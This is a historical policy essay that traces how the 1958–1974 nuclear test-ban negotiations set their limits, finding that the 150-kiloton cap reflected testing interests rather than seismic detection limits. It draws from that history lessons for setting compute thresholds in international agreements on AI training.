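# Setting Treaty Limits by What Can Be Monitored: Nuclear Test Thresholds and AI Training Triggers

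## What does it mean to set a limit by what can be monitored?

A nuclear test treaty is an agreement in which states promise not to set off nuclear explosions in certain places, above a certain size, or at all. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 banned nuclear explosions of every size. Neither side in the Cold War would take the other's word, so arguments about how much to forbid were always also arguments about how much could be checked from outside. On one reading of the two treaties, the negotiators set the limits by what their instruments could monitor. Some people now drafting international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) look to test bans as precedents, so it matters whether that reading is right.

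### Yield, and why a buried explosion shows up far away

Yield is the energy a nuclear explosion releases. It is measured in kilotons, each equal to the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and is often compared with the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Edward Ifft, deputy to the chief US negotiator in 1974, puts that bomb at about 15 kilotons in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions, gave 13 in the *Executive Summary* of *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988). By either estimate, a test at the 1974 limit had ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, or slightly more.

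An earlier treaty, of 1963, had already limited the two countries to testing underground, which made monitoring largely a job for seismologists. A nuclear device exploded in a sealed hole pushes equally in every direction on the walls of the cavity it creates, sending a wave of compression through the surrounding rock and out through the Earth. The wave generally carries only a few percent of the explosion's energy, but modern seismometers can detect extremely small motions. They are limited less by their own sensitivity than by background shaking from wind, ocean waves and even rush-hour traffic. On 11 July 1985 a group of instruments in Norway recorded a Soviet test of 0.25 kilotons, about a sixtieth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, from 3,800 kilometres away. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the signal was about thirty times the noise level, which means that much smaller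 explosions would also have been detectable.

### Detection, identification and yield estimation

The Norwegian recording showed that ground motion from a quarter-kiloton explosion could be detected. But monitoring in the sense a treaty needs did not reach that low, because detection is only the first step.

Detection means recognising that a seismic event has happened and locating it. The Office of Technology Assessment judged in 1988 that a network with no stations inside the Soviet Union could detect explosions below 1 kiloton anywhere in the country, if the device was in good contact with the surrounding rock. More stations, placed closer, could lower that threshold to almost any level.

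Identification means telling a nuclear explosion apart from other events that shake the ground, such as earthquakes, rock bursts in mines and quarry blasts. Much of this is easy, because more than 90 percent of seismic events in the Soviet Union were either too deep for an explosion or in an implausible place for one. For the rest, seismologists look at how the source generates waves. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, while an earthquake happens when two blocks of crust slip past each other, which sends out strong shear waves (the rock moves sideways to the direction of travel). Quarry blasts are harder to distinguish because they are also explosions. Miners usually fire large charges in a rapid series, perhaps 0.2 seconds apart, which can leave a recognisable pattern in the seismic record, but the absence of this pattern does not prove that the blast was nuclear.

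Instruments must record an event clearly before anyone can identify it, so the limit for identification is always higher than the limit for detection. The office put the identification limit at about 1 kiloton for a network outside the Soviet Union, provided the tester made no attempt to hide the explosion. A tester who muffled the explosion, for example by setting it off in a large underground cavity, could exceed that limit without the test being identified. The office considered that monitoring from outside gave high confidence against every credible method of evasion only above 10 kilotons.

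Yield estimation is the remaining task: working out how large an identified explosion was. The seismologist measures the size of a particular wave on the recording, corrects it for distance and for conditions at the recording station, and arrives at a seismic magnitude, *m*. Magnitude and yield, *Y*, are related roughly by

m = a + b log₁₀(Y)

with *Y* in kilotons. Because of the logarithm, multiplying the yield by ten adds *b* to the magnitude, whatever the starting point. To find *a* and *b* one needs explosions of known yield. Peacock (2026), in *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, shows the procedure in its simplest form: plot the magnitudes against the logarithms of the yields the Soviets announced, then fit a straight line. Peacock left out explosions in cavities and those near the surface, so the line holds only for confined explosions in solid rock.

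The restriction hints at the main difficulty, which is that *a* and *b* are not constants of nature. They depend on the rock around the device and on the path the waves take. Under the American test site in Nevada the deep rock is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and it soaks up much of the seismic energy. Under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan the rock is old, cold and solid, and the waves come through strongly. The same bomb therefore produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan, and an analyst who applies Nevada's constants there will overestimate its yield. The formula also shows how fast such a mistake grows. Solved for yield it reads

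Y = 10^((m − a)/b)

so an error in *a* multiplies the estimate instead of merely adding to it. If *b* were exactly 1 (in practice it is usually somewhat lower, which makes matters worse), setting *a* wrong by 0.3 would double the estimate or halve it. In the 1980s errors of this kind fed American charges that Moscow was cheating.

### What a ban needs and what a cap needs

Under a complete ban, a nuclear explosion of any size is a violation. To prove one, the monitoring side has to detect an event and identify it as a nuclear explosion. Under a numerical cap, explosions below the limit are legal and expected. Detection and identification then establish only that a test took place, which both sides may have known in advance, and judging compliance depends entirely on the yield estimate.

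Threshold treaties and test bans are hard to monitor for different reasons. A cap of 150 kilotons is so far above the detection limit that seismologists would detect any explosion that violated it. But a legal test of 140 kilotons and an illegal one of 160 are hard to distinguish from another continent, because they differ by less than 0.06 of a magnitude unit if *b* is 1 or lower. What can be monitored under a cap therefore depends on the margin of error in the yield estimate. Under a ban, monitors don't need to measure yield so precisely, but they do need to distinguish very small explosions from quarry blasts and minor earthquakes, so what can be monitored depends on the smallest explosion they can identify.

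(The relation between magnitude and yield does have a use under a ban, though not for reaching a verdict. *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions* traces its role in test-ban talks back to 1958. The interest at first was in how many earthquakes a year, in a given area, would be at least as large as an explosion of some chosen yield. That number is the size of the identification problem. The National Research Council, in *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), likewise noted that anyone assessing the monitoring of a comprehensive ban has to define the threshold level in magnitudes.)

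How well a country can monitor a limit also depends partly on what the negotiators agree to. Seismic stations inside the other country, advance notice of large industrial blasts and a right of inspection all lower the yield below which a test could go unnoticed. But there will always be some yield below which nobody can be confident of detecting a test. The Office of Technology Assessment called the point at which uncertainty becomes unacceptable "a political judgment" that depends on how much harm an undetected test could do, how likely the other side is to try one, and how much the treaty is worth. People who agree on the seismic evidence can therefore still disagree about whether a treaty is verifiable. On that view, even a total ban can count as adequately verifiable if its benefits outweigh the risk from small tests that might go undetected.

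### The treaties

In 1963 President Kennedy settled for a partial test ban because, as Ifft recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev resisted on-site inspections. The 1974 cap was followed in 1976 by a companion agreement on nuclear explosions for civil purposes, such as digging canals or putting out oil-well fires. Without it, a state could have tested a large weapon and claimed that the explosion was for civil use. *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the geological data that the two sides were to exchange so that compliance with the 1974 cap could be checked, and the much more intrusive protocol they agreed in 1990.

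The 1996 treaty covers both military and peaceful explosions, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2024), and that requires ratification by all 44 named states. *History of the Treaty*, from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), lists nine that have not ratified: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

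| Treaty | What it forbids | Means of checking | In force? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water; underground ones that spread radioactive debris across a border | Each state's own remote monitoring, without inspections | Yes, since 10 October 1963 | FAS; Office of Technology Assessment |
| 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | At first, remote seismic monitoring helped by exchanged data on geology and past yields; under the 1990 protocol, also yield measurement at the site (tests planned above 50 kilotons) and on-site inspection (above 35) | Yes, since 11 December 1990; both sides announced in 1976 that they would observe the cap | FAS; Ifft |
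| 1976 Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | Single peaceful explosions above 150 kilotons; groups of them above 1,500 in total | On-site inspection of large group explosions | Yes, since 11 December 1990 | Ifft |
| 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All nuclear explosions, military or peaceful | A global monitoring network, already running; on-site inspection after entry into force | No | OECD Nuclear Energy Agency; NTI; UNODA |

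Outside those nine, support for the comprehensive ban is close to universal. In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify (CTBTO, *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region*, 2026), though Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The informal halt to testing looks less secure than it did. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty at divisive time*, reports that the United States and Russia both threatened late in 2025 to resume tests, and that President Trump accused Russia and China of already conducting them, which they deny. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* noted in September 2026 that the United States had not resumed testing. North Korea is the only country to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in 2017.

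### Training runs, training compute and triggers

An AI model gets its abilities in a training run, in which many specialised chips process data and adjust the model's internal numbers step by step. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. Chip speed is a separate quantity, measured in operations per second. The article also warns that there is no standard way to count training compute. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase that gives a model its general knowledge, and leave out earlier trial runs and later refinements. A training trigger is the amount of compute at which a duty begins, such as giving notice, admitting inspectors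 or obtaining a licence. It can be well below the threshold above which an agreement bans training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use both in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Runs above 10²² FLOP, about a week's work for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, would need approval and monitoring, and runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.

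That draft cites the 1974 cap by name, for reasons that apply to numerical limits in general. It argues that a number avoids the disputes that vaguer language invites, and that the cap on yield hindered the development of larger warheads, much as a cap on compute is supposed to hinder the development of more dangerous models. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit compute instead, which they call "relatively easy to define and measure." *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, describes the common design as a training compute threshold with regulation for the AI systems that exceed it.

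Nuclear agreements also offer experience to draw on. Much of the literature on verifying arms control treaties concerns them because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) observes, verification is especially developed there. The monitoring problems are also similar. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, the hidden facilities that could commit one become harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings, until searching for them becomes intractable. Likewise, a seismologist would struggle to pick a half-kiloton test out of a year's quarry blasts.

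If negotiators set the nuclear test limits at the smallest explosions that could be reliably monitored, the lesson for AI seems to be that an agreement should set its limit at the smallest training run outsiders can reliably detect and measure. Any dangerous run below that limit would then be legal. If negotiators chose the test limits for other reasons and left seismologists to work out how to monitor them, the treaties are not precedents for this approach. We therefore need to establish whether monitoring capability determined the limits of 150 kilotons and zero before we can say whether it should determine the limits on AI training.

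## Where did the idea of a threshold fitted to seismic detection come from?

In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists from East and West meet to study how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Khrushchev at first refused, saying that a ban was a political matter, not a scientific one. He agreed after Eisenhower replied that technical studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the two governments understood that sentence differently. The Soviets expected the scientists to settle the details of a treaty that was coming anyway, while the Americans expected them to find out whether a treaty was feasible at all. Given the American view, it was natural to ask which tests could be monitored well enough for a treaty to ban them.

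### Five kilotons

The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. They agreed fairly easily about explosions in the air and the sea. Underground tests were harder, because seismic waves were the only signal that escaped, and they had only one contained nuclear explosion to learn from: Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton shot the United States had fired under Nevada in September 1957. The Western delegates trusted only one method of telling explosions from earthquakes. After an explosion, the ground at every distant station should first move up, whereas an earthquake should make it first move down at some of them. A station can read that first movement only if the signal is clearly stronger than the background noise. Smaller explosions produce weaker signals, so identifying them requires more stations.

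Jacobson and Stein (1966) found in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* that the American scientists had no instructions on how small an explosion the system needed to detect, and the delegations ended up bargaining over the number of stations. Yevgeni Fedorov, who led the Soviet side, proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Western scientists estimated that these would identify 90 percent of 20-kiloton explosions but only half of 5-kiloton ones. Two young American physicists calculated that a 90 percent success rate at 1 kiloton would take about 650 posts, and Fedorov made clear that Moscow would not accept them. Sir William Penney, for Britain, then suggested about 170, which would identify as natural about 90 percent of continental earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Within a week both sides had accepted something close to his proposal.

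The experts estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would still be impossible to distinguish from 5-kiloton explosions, and inspectors might have to visit those sites. The number would rise steeply at lower yields. In the 1958 American study *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground*, Brown and Bethe had expected about 35 such earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union at 5 kilotons and about 300 at 1 kiloton.

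James Fisk, the head of the American delegation, pressed Washington on whether Penney's network would leave an acceptable risk, but got no answer. The 5-kiloton figure was a technical estimate of what 170 posts could do, but the number of posts was a compromise between what the Americans wanted and what the Soviets would accept.

### Two more explosions

That October the United States fired another series of underground tests. Two of them, Logan (5 kilotons) and Blanca (19 kilotons), gave records good enough to check the experts' work. Seismologists concluded that they had overestimated Rainier's magnitude and lowered it from 4.25 to 4.06. They had relied on seven nearby stations, which gave unusually high readings for the new tests too, and had ignored three others that recorded nothing from Rainier.

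The correction of 0.19 mattered because small earthquakes greatly outnumber larger ones, so an explosion that looks slightly weaker can be confused with many more earthquakes. It was well within the stated margin of error of 0.4, and the scientists who first briefed the Western negotiators did not think it very significant. The new records also suggested that the first movement had to be three times as large as the noise, rather than twice, before anyone could read its direction reliably.

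In January 1959 the Americans told the Soviets that the Geneva network would reach its 90 percent mark at about 20 kilotons instead of 5. An American panel under Lloyd Berkner then estimated that 1,500 earthquakes a year worldwide could be mistaken for explosions of 5 kilotons or more. Better equipment could cut that to 300. At 20 kilotons or more, the figures were 60 and 15.

The Soviets at first refused to discuss the data because the seismographs were not the model specified in Geneva. They later objected, with more reason, that the Americans had averaged in readings from stations roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres away, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves, and that this had lowered the magnitudes. In hindsight, Soviet optimism about monitoring was closer to the truth. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that the Soviet Union and China would have at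 least 100 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from 5-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s it was apparent that the number was about zero.

### Decoupling

Meanwhile Edward Teller, who directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore and firmly opposed a test ban, had asked scientists there and at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, how a violator might evade detection by the Geneva network. Most of their ideas were impractical. The exception, proposed by Albert Latter of RAND, became known as decoupling.

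An explosion packed tightly into rock crushes and permanently deforms its surroundings, which sends out a strong seismic wave. If the explosion is set off in a large enough cavity, the rock is under less strain and springs back, so the wave is much weaker. Latter thought the reduction might be as much as 300-fold, which would leave the network able to detect only the very largest tests. The Berkner panel thought a reduction of about tenfold was more likely. Chemical explosions in cavities in 1960 supported the principle, though the reduction was less than 300-fold.

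American officials kept Latter's theory that a cavity could muffle an explosion secret for most of 1959, partly because they feared it would teach Moscow how to cheat. Opponents of a ban were more worried about the cavity, but in public they had to argue from the October explosions, and supporters could not answer an argument they had not heard. Hans Bethe, a physicist who favoured a ban, had told the 1958 conference that this kind of muffling would not work, but he came to accept the theory and helped present it to Soviet scientists late in 1959. The Soviets were outraged that a government that supposedly wanted an agreement would spend money on ways around it. After several meetings they conceded that the theory was valid, but said that nobody had shown it could work in practice.

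Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, observes that opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying, while supporters stressed the difficulty of hiding a test in a cavity and the consequences of being caught. Both sides had a point, and the physics could not settle which was being reasonable. Building a suitable cavity did prove hard. An American project to prepare one for a test of just 0.1 kilotons, budgeted at $3.2 million in 1962, had spent more than that by 1965 without starting on the cavity, even though its engineers did not have to hide their work.

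### Magnitude 4.75

In April 1959 Eisenhower offered a ban on only atmospheric and ocean tests, and Khrushchev rejected it. After the technical talks broke down that December, the president's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, explored including underground tests by forbidding only those that the network could monitor. At a meeting in January 1960, he reported that it was technically possible to define a threshold by the magnitude of the events the control system detected, according to the *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*. The Defense Department wanted to hold the idea back. *Memorandum for the Record by Keeny* notes its complaint that Kistiakowsky's options fixed the number of inspections "arbitrarily", without a proper relationship to the scientific facts.

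The United States presented its proposal on 11 February 1960. Eisenhower (1960), in *The President's News Conference*, said it would end tests in all the environments "that can now be effectively controlled." Underground, the ban would cover explosions of seismic magnitude 4.75 and above, and the three nuclear powers would do joint research aimed at lowering that threshold. The limit came directly from a detection capability. American experts equated magnitude 4.75 with 19 or 20 kilotons, about the yield at which the Geneva network was now expected to identify 90 percent of events.

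Magnitude had the advantage that seismologists could calculate it from their recordings. A limit in kilotons would have required them to convert magnitude to yield, and in 1960 the Americans' conversion rested on three explosions at one site, all in the same kind of volcanic rock. The number of suspicious earthquakes, and so the demand for inspections, also depended on magnitude. A magnitude limit would also have allowed any decoupled (muffled) explosion that stayed below 4.75, whatever its yield.

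But anyone who wanted to know what the limit meant for weapons still had to make the conversion. The formulas that Richards and Zavales collected give very different answers:

| Conversion | Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, as apparently used by Romney in this period | m = 3.9 + 0.67 log₁₀(Y) | about 19 kilotons |
| Nevada, published in 1981 | m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀(Y) | about 10 kilotons |
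| Main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, published in 1992 | m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(Y) | about 2.5 kilotons |

The same threshold would therefore have limited tests at the Soviets' main site to about a quarter of the yield permitted in Nevada. An early hint of this came in March 1960, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia and reported a signal equivalent to 5 kilotons under Rainier's conditions. Latter did not believe them, because they gave no confirming details.

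Detection capability did not determine a single value for the threshold. The American plan called for inspecting 20 percent of all located events above the threshold, or 30 percent of the unidentified ones if the two sides could agree on how to define them. Either formula implied about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union. A lower threshold would have meant more inspections, so choosing it also meant deciding how many foreign inspectors to ask Moscow to admit. Jacobson and Stein add that the proposal suited Americans who wanted to keep testing smaller weapons.

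Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet negotiator, objected at once that the proposal left small tests legal and invited a new arms race. He also pointed out that the scientists had just failed to agree on how to determine magnitude. Yet on 19 March he accepted the threshold of magnitude 4.75, on condition that all parties also stop testing below it while their scientists did the joint research. Ten days later Eisenhower and Prime Minister Macmillan offered a voluntary moratorium below the threshold, for a period still to be agreed. The Soviets wanted four or five years, and did not want the parties to be automatically free to test when it ended. The West thought that too long and insisted on its freedom to decide afterwards. Neither side had settled the number of inspections.

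Research could have narrowed this disagreement but not ended it. An American paper of the time, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, predicted that better seismology after two years of research "will not change the nature of the political decision," because the smallest tests could still go undetected.

The negotiators never had to face that decision. The summit planned for May collapsed after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and in 1961 both countries resumed testing. In December of that year, a 3-kiloton American shot called Gnome, fired in New Mexico salt, produced larger signals than the 5-kiloton Logan shot had. This was the first clear sign to the Americans that the relation between magnitude and yield varied by region. Seismologists also used the recordings to estimate Gnome's depth, and got about 130 kilometres instead of the real 350 metres or so. They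 would have classed an event that deep as an earthquake. In March 1962 the United States dropped the 4.75 threshold from its proposals, citing the difficulty of determining magnitude, and returned to proposing a complete ban with inspections.

### Three inspections or seven

On-site inspections were meant to deal with the events that seismographs left in doubt. Inspectors could look for signs of a test, above all radioactive debris underground. The Soviets regarded the inspectors as potential spies. The Soviets had offered three visits a year when the Americans were asking for twenty. The Americans lowered their demand to eight to ten by late 1962 and to seven in 1963, but Khrushchev still would not accept more than three.

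Improved seismology made some of the American concessions possible. When researchers replaced estimates based on earthquake records from 1932 and 1936, the expected number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 fell from 100 a year to about 40. American officials thought only 10 to 15 of these would remain unidentified. But no calculation determined whether the quota should be seven visits or three. Neither quota would have covered every doubtful event, particularly under a ban with no lower limit, so the value of either was that a cheat would fear being caught. Daley calls both numbers political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

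Richards and Zavales doubt that Kennedy could have won the two-thirds of the Senate he needed for a complete ban, even if he and the Soviets had agreed on a number of inspections. Romney testified in March 1963 that the proposed system could detect most tests down to 1 kiloton in granite, but that decoupling might weaken a signal by a factor of 200. In July Khrushchev offered a ban that excluded underground tests, and for the first time he did not insist on a moratorium on them. The treaty signed that summer contained no verification clauses, because its drafters assumed that each country could monitor the others from outside their borders.

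By exempting underground tests, the treaty arguably set a limit fitted to monitoring, based on where a test took place instead of its yield. But the American Joint Chiefs of Staff also wanted the exemption. They told the Senate that their support for the treaty depended on an extensive programme of underground testing, and Kennedy agreed to the programme.

### Better seismology, the same demand

The most useful method for identifying explosions came just too late for the negotiators. In 1963 seismologists showed that surface waves, which travel along the outside of the Earth, were five to ten times larger for most of the earthquakes they had studied than for any explosion with similar short-period waves. By comparing surface waves with short-period waves, they no longer had to rely on the direction of a faint first movement. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s this method could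 have supported the 4.75 limit, with some extra stations for Eurasia.

American arms control officials revived that limit in 1965 and 1966. Burr (2010) records in *The Test Ban Challenge* that the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, opposed it because it would "impose serious inhibitions" on underground testing. The commission's objection now applied even if the limit could be monitored.

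Senator Edmund Muskie (1973) told the Senate in February of that year that seismologists could reliably distinguish explosions from earthquakes down to a few kilotons, and that strategic weapons had ten times that yield. He said inspections could help only between about one kiloton and a few, because seismographs were enough above that range and detected no event for inspectors to investigate below it. The 1971 Senate staff report that he put into the record was a little more cautious. In it, the staff wrote that a magnitude 4.0 explosion might be about 1.5 kilotons in granite but 12 in loose, dry soil, and that the network needed to identify events that small did not yet exist and might cost $200 million. They called judging the adequacy of monitoring "a highly inexact art," but still thought that inspection should be carefully reconsidered, since the purpose of monitoring was to make cheating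 not worth the risk.

The official US position, that a complete test ban required on-site inspection, had not changed since 1963, but in private the White House staff no longer found it convincing. Odeen (1972), in *Memorandum From the Director of the Program Analysis Staff, National Security Council*, told Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, that "attainable national means appear adequate for verification" and that the demand for inspections was losing credibility. He accepted that very small secret tests might succeed, but his staff's study had concluded that they were unlikely to produce warheads that could upset the strategic balance. The Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs and the Atomic Energy Commission leaned towards rejecting a complete ban for strategic reasons, and used the possibility of cheating to strengthen their case.

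By 1972, it was fairly well known which tests monitors could identify, but this knowledge did not change the policy. The government had little reason to say that the monitoring was good enough as long as it did not want a complete ban. Odeen advised keeping the old position through that year's election. His options for afterwards included ways to "extract more mileage from verification by introducing new complicating conditions", and a threshold ban that would still permit "yields adequate to most purposes", perhaps 100 to 200 kilotons.

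## Why did the 1974 treaty stop at 150 kilotons?

Odeen suggested a cap of 100 to 200 kilotons because it would let the United States keep doing most of the tests it wanted. Two years later, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on 150. The declassified record rules out the common explanation that this was the smallest explosion seismographs could reliably detect at the time.

In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, which reviewed the options for Kissinger early in 1974, Lodal estimated that distant seismographs could detect and identify all but about 2 percent of events equivalent to more than 5 kilotons. That left about four doubtful events a year. A country that muffled its explosion might in theory hide a test of up to 50 kilotons, though the chance of discovery by other means would rise with the yield. The treaty's 150-kiloton limit was 30 times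 the first figure and three times the second.

Compliance with a cap depends on yield estimates, but the uncertainty in those estimates cannot explain why anyone would prefer a limit of 150 kilotons to one of 50. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, a test of 150 kilotons may look like 75 or 300, and a test of 50 may look like 25 or 100, so the doubt is about as serious at either limit. Lodal thought the United States could verify a threshold of magnitude 4.5, or 5 to 50 kilotons depending on the hardness of the rock, "with high confidence".

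### The options in March

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, had told Kissinger in February that Moscow was interested in doing something about nuclear testing at that summer's summit. On 21 March, before Kissinger left for talks in Moscow, Lodal and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, the counselor of the State Department, sent him a second memorandum, *Threshold Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip*. In it, they compared three possible thresholds, expressed in seismic magnitude as in the American proposal of 1960.

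| Magnitude | Yield it would allow | What they expected |
|---|---|---|
| 5.75 | About 140 kilotons in hard rock | Ridicule abroad unless the limit was due to come down; least resistance from the weapons agencies |
| 4.5 | 5 kilotons in hard rock to 50 in soft | Senate approval; an end to almost all useful peaceful explosions |
| 4.0 | 2 to 20 kilotons | A severe obstacle to new nuclear powers that joined; more reason to muffle tests |

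They wrote that a major attraction of a threshold was that it could suit what each country was able to verify with its own instruments, and added in brackets "and consistent with the level of testing we wish to continue". This second condition had more influence on the number, because any threshold from about 5 kilotons upwards would have met the first. The wish to go on testing favoured a number near the top of the table. The first condition looks like support for the common explanation only when it is quoted without the second.

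The table does support one monitoring argument for a high limit. At magnitude 4.5, a test on the threshold might be anything from 5 to 50 kilotons, depending on the rock. At 5.75 the ambiguity nearly disappears, because the soft rock did not go deep enough to contain such a large explosion and the tester would have to use hard rock. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt did not make this argument in the declassified text, though one paragraph of their verification discussion is still secret. In any case, information about the geology of the test sites could reduce the same ambiguity at a lower limit.

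They advised Kissinger to propose either no number or a very high one, such as 5.75, until a study was finished and the agencies were closer to agreement. The Atomic Energy Commission, the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed any threshold, partly because they feared it would lead to a complete ban, but they would object least to a high one. Kissinger's advisers expected little from the treaty. Its main benefit would once have been to stop the Soviets from developing small warheads for destroying American missile silos, but the Soviets had probably tested suitable warheads already. The advisers' memorandum called a threshold ban "essentially a cosmetic agreement with little real significance". Lodal had used the same words in his earlier memorandum, so the verdict applied to threshold bans in general, not just the highest option.

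### Nixon's floor

In June the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission, which used and built the weapons, set out their terms in *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974). According to an archive's summary, they wanted a threshold of magnitude 5.8, with five tests a year allowed above it for a limited period. They also wanted the treaty to leave room for modernising American nuclear forces and certifying the weapons already deployed, and to include clear means of checking Soviet compliance. By the conversion in the March memorandum, magnitude 5.8 is about 160 kilotons in hard rock, close to the eventual limit.

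In *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, Kissinger (1974) told the agencies that President Nixon had decided a threshold ban was acceptable in principle, but that the threshold "must be at least 100 KT". A government looking for the lowest limit it could monitor would be unlikely to set such a minimum. Nixon also ordered a programme to complete all essential tests above 100 kilotons before the treaty could take effect.

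Monitoring did matter to how the threshold was expressed. Under the same directive, the United States would accept a yield instead of a seismic magnitude only if the Soviets supplied adequate geological information and confined their weapons tests to specific sites. These conditions applied to any yield limit, whether 100 kilotons or 200.

### The summit

The threshold was still undecided when Nixon arrived in Moscow on 27 June. The leaders settled on 150 kilotons in a conversation recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Kissinger reported that the American side had proposed that figure that morning, as a single threshold. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained that the Americans would not accept a complete ban, but then said he was "fully aware of the tasks you want to solve" and would accept 150, which he called "a big concession on our part".

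Nobody in this exchange gave a seismological reason for the number. Brezhnev was more concerned with presentation, because a treaty that allowed 150-kiloton tests might look like a continuation of the arms race. He asked for a commitment to keep working towards a complete ban, so that people would see the cap as temporary. Kissinger agreed to the goal but refused a deadline.

On 1 July the Americans suggested that the treaty's five-year review should expressly include a possible reduction of the permitted yield. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that day's meeting, Gromyko wanted the words removed and called them "a kind of mine planted under the agreement". Kissinger gave way once Gromyko confirmed that either side could raise the matter anyway. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had warned in March that a cap this high would be "an international laughing matter" without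 a firm commitment to a schedule for lowering it, but the treaty included no such schedule.

### Three recollections

The papers above date from 1974. Several participants also described the choice years later, but they remember different starting points for the bargaining.

Ernest Graves, an Army general then in charge of military applications at the Atomic Energy Commission, recalled a proposed limit of 50 kilotons. He asked the weapons laboratories to study it, and they concluded that it would seriously hinder work on better designs. He favored continued testing partly because it could save money. If designers could halve a warhead's weight without reducing its yield, the missile carrying it could be smaller and cheaper. Graves said his side's efforts had tripled the limit. The 50-kiloton proposal he remembered may have been the March option of magnitude 4.5, which Lodal and Sonnenfeldt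 equated with 50 kilotons in soft rock, but he did not mention magnitudes.

William Hyland, an aide to Kissinger, remembered the number coming down. His account survives through Roland Timerbaev, a Foreign Ministry member of the Soviet delegation, who quoted his own diary in a memoir for the PIR Center, a Russian research institute. At an American embassy reception in March 1984, Hyland told him that the US military had wanted 600 kilotons. Kissinger objected, and he and Gromyko agreed on 200. Kissinger then decided that this was still a bit high, so Nixon proposed 150 at the summit. The Soviet leaders went into another room to discuss it. When they returned, Brezhnev accepted, but Gromyko held out for 200 until Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, told him to sit down and listen. (The part about Kosygin came from the Soviet interpreter.)

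Hyland attended the summit meeting, but this is a second-hand account of a conversation ten years later, and it differs from the official record in several places. In the official record, the Americans had already proposed 150 kilotons to Gromyko that morning, and Brezhnev mentions that the Soviet side had conferred just before the meeting, not during it. Gromyko does not object, and he supplies the word "kilotons" when Brezhnev pauses after "150". The note-taker might have left out an awkward moment, and the record does not rule out an earlier understanding at 200 kilotons. But Hyland is the only source for the 600-kiloton figure. The closest thing in the papers is the agencies' request for five tests a year above the threshold.

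Ifft, the former deputy head of the American delegation, recalled that it became clear the United States would choose a limit between 100 and 200 kilotons, though some of his colleagues wanted a higher one. Near the end of the talks, the chief negotiator, Walter Stoessel, asked each member of the delegation to recommend a number. Members from the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended lower numbers than members from the Defense Department. Ifft also mentioned a practical limit unrelated to verification, which was that large tests in Nevada were shaking buildings in Las Vegas.

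Ifft's version fits the documents best, because his range begins at the floor Nixon had set and includes the rough equivalent of magnitude 5.8. The other two could also be right, since Graves could have been pushing a low proposal up while Kissinger was pushing a high one down. In all three versions the argument is about how much testing to keep, and none of the men remembered 150 kilotons as the limit of what seismographs could detect.

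### From magnitude to kilotons

Verification did affect how the negotiators wrote the limit, including their choice of kilotons rather than seismic magnitude as the unit. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt warned that a country might break a magnitude limit by accident because seismic signals are unpredictable.

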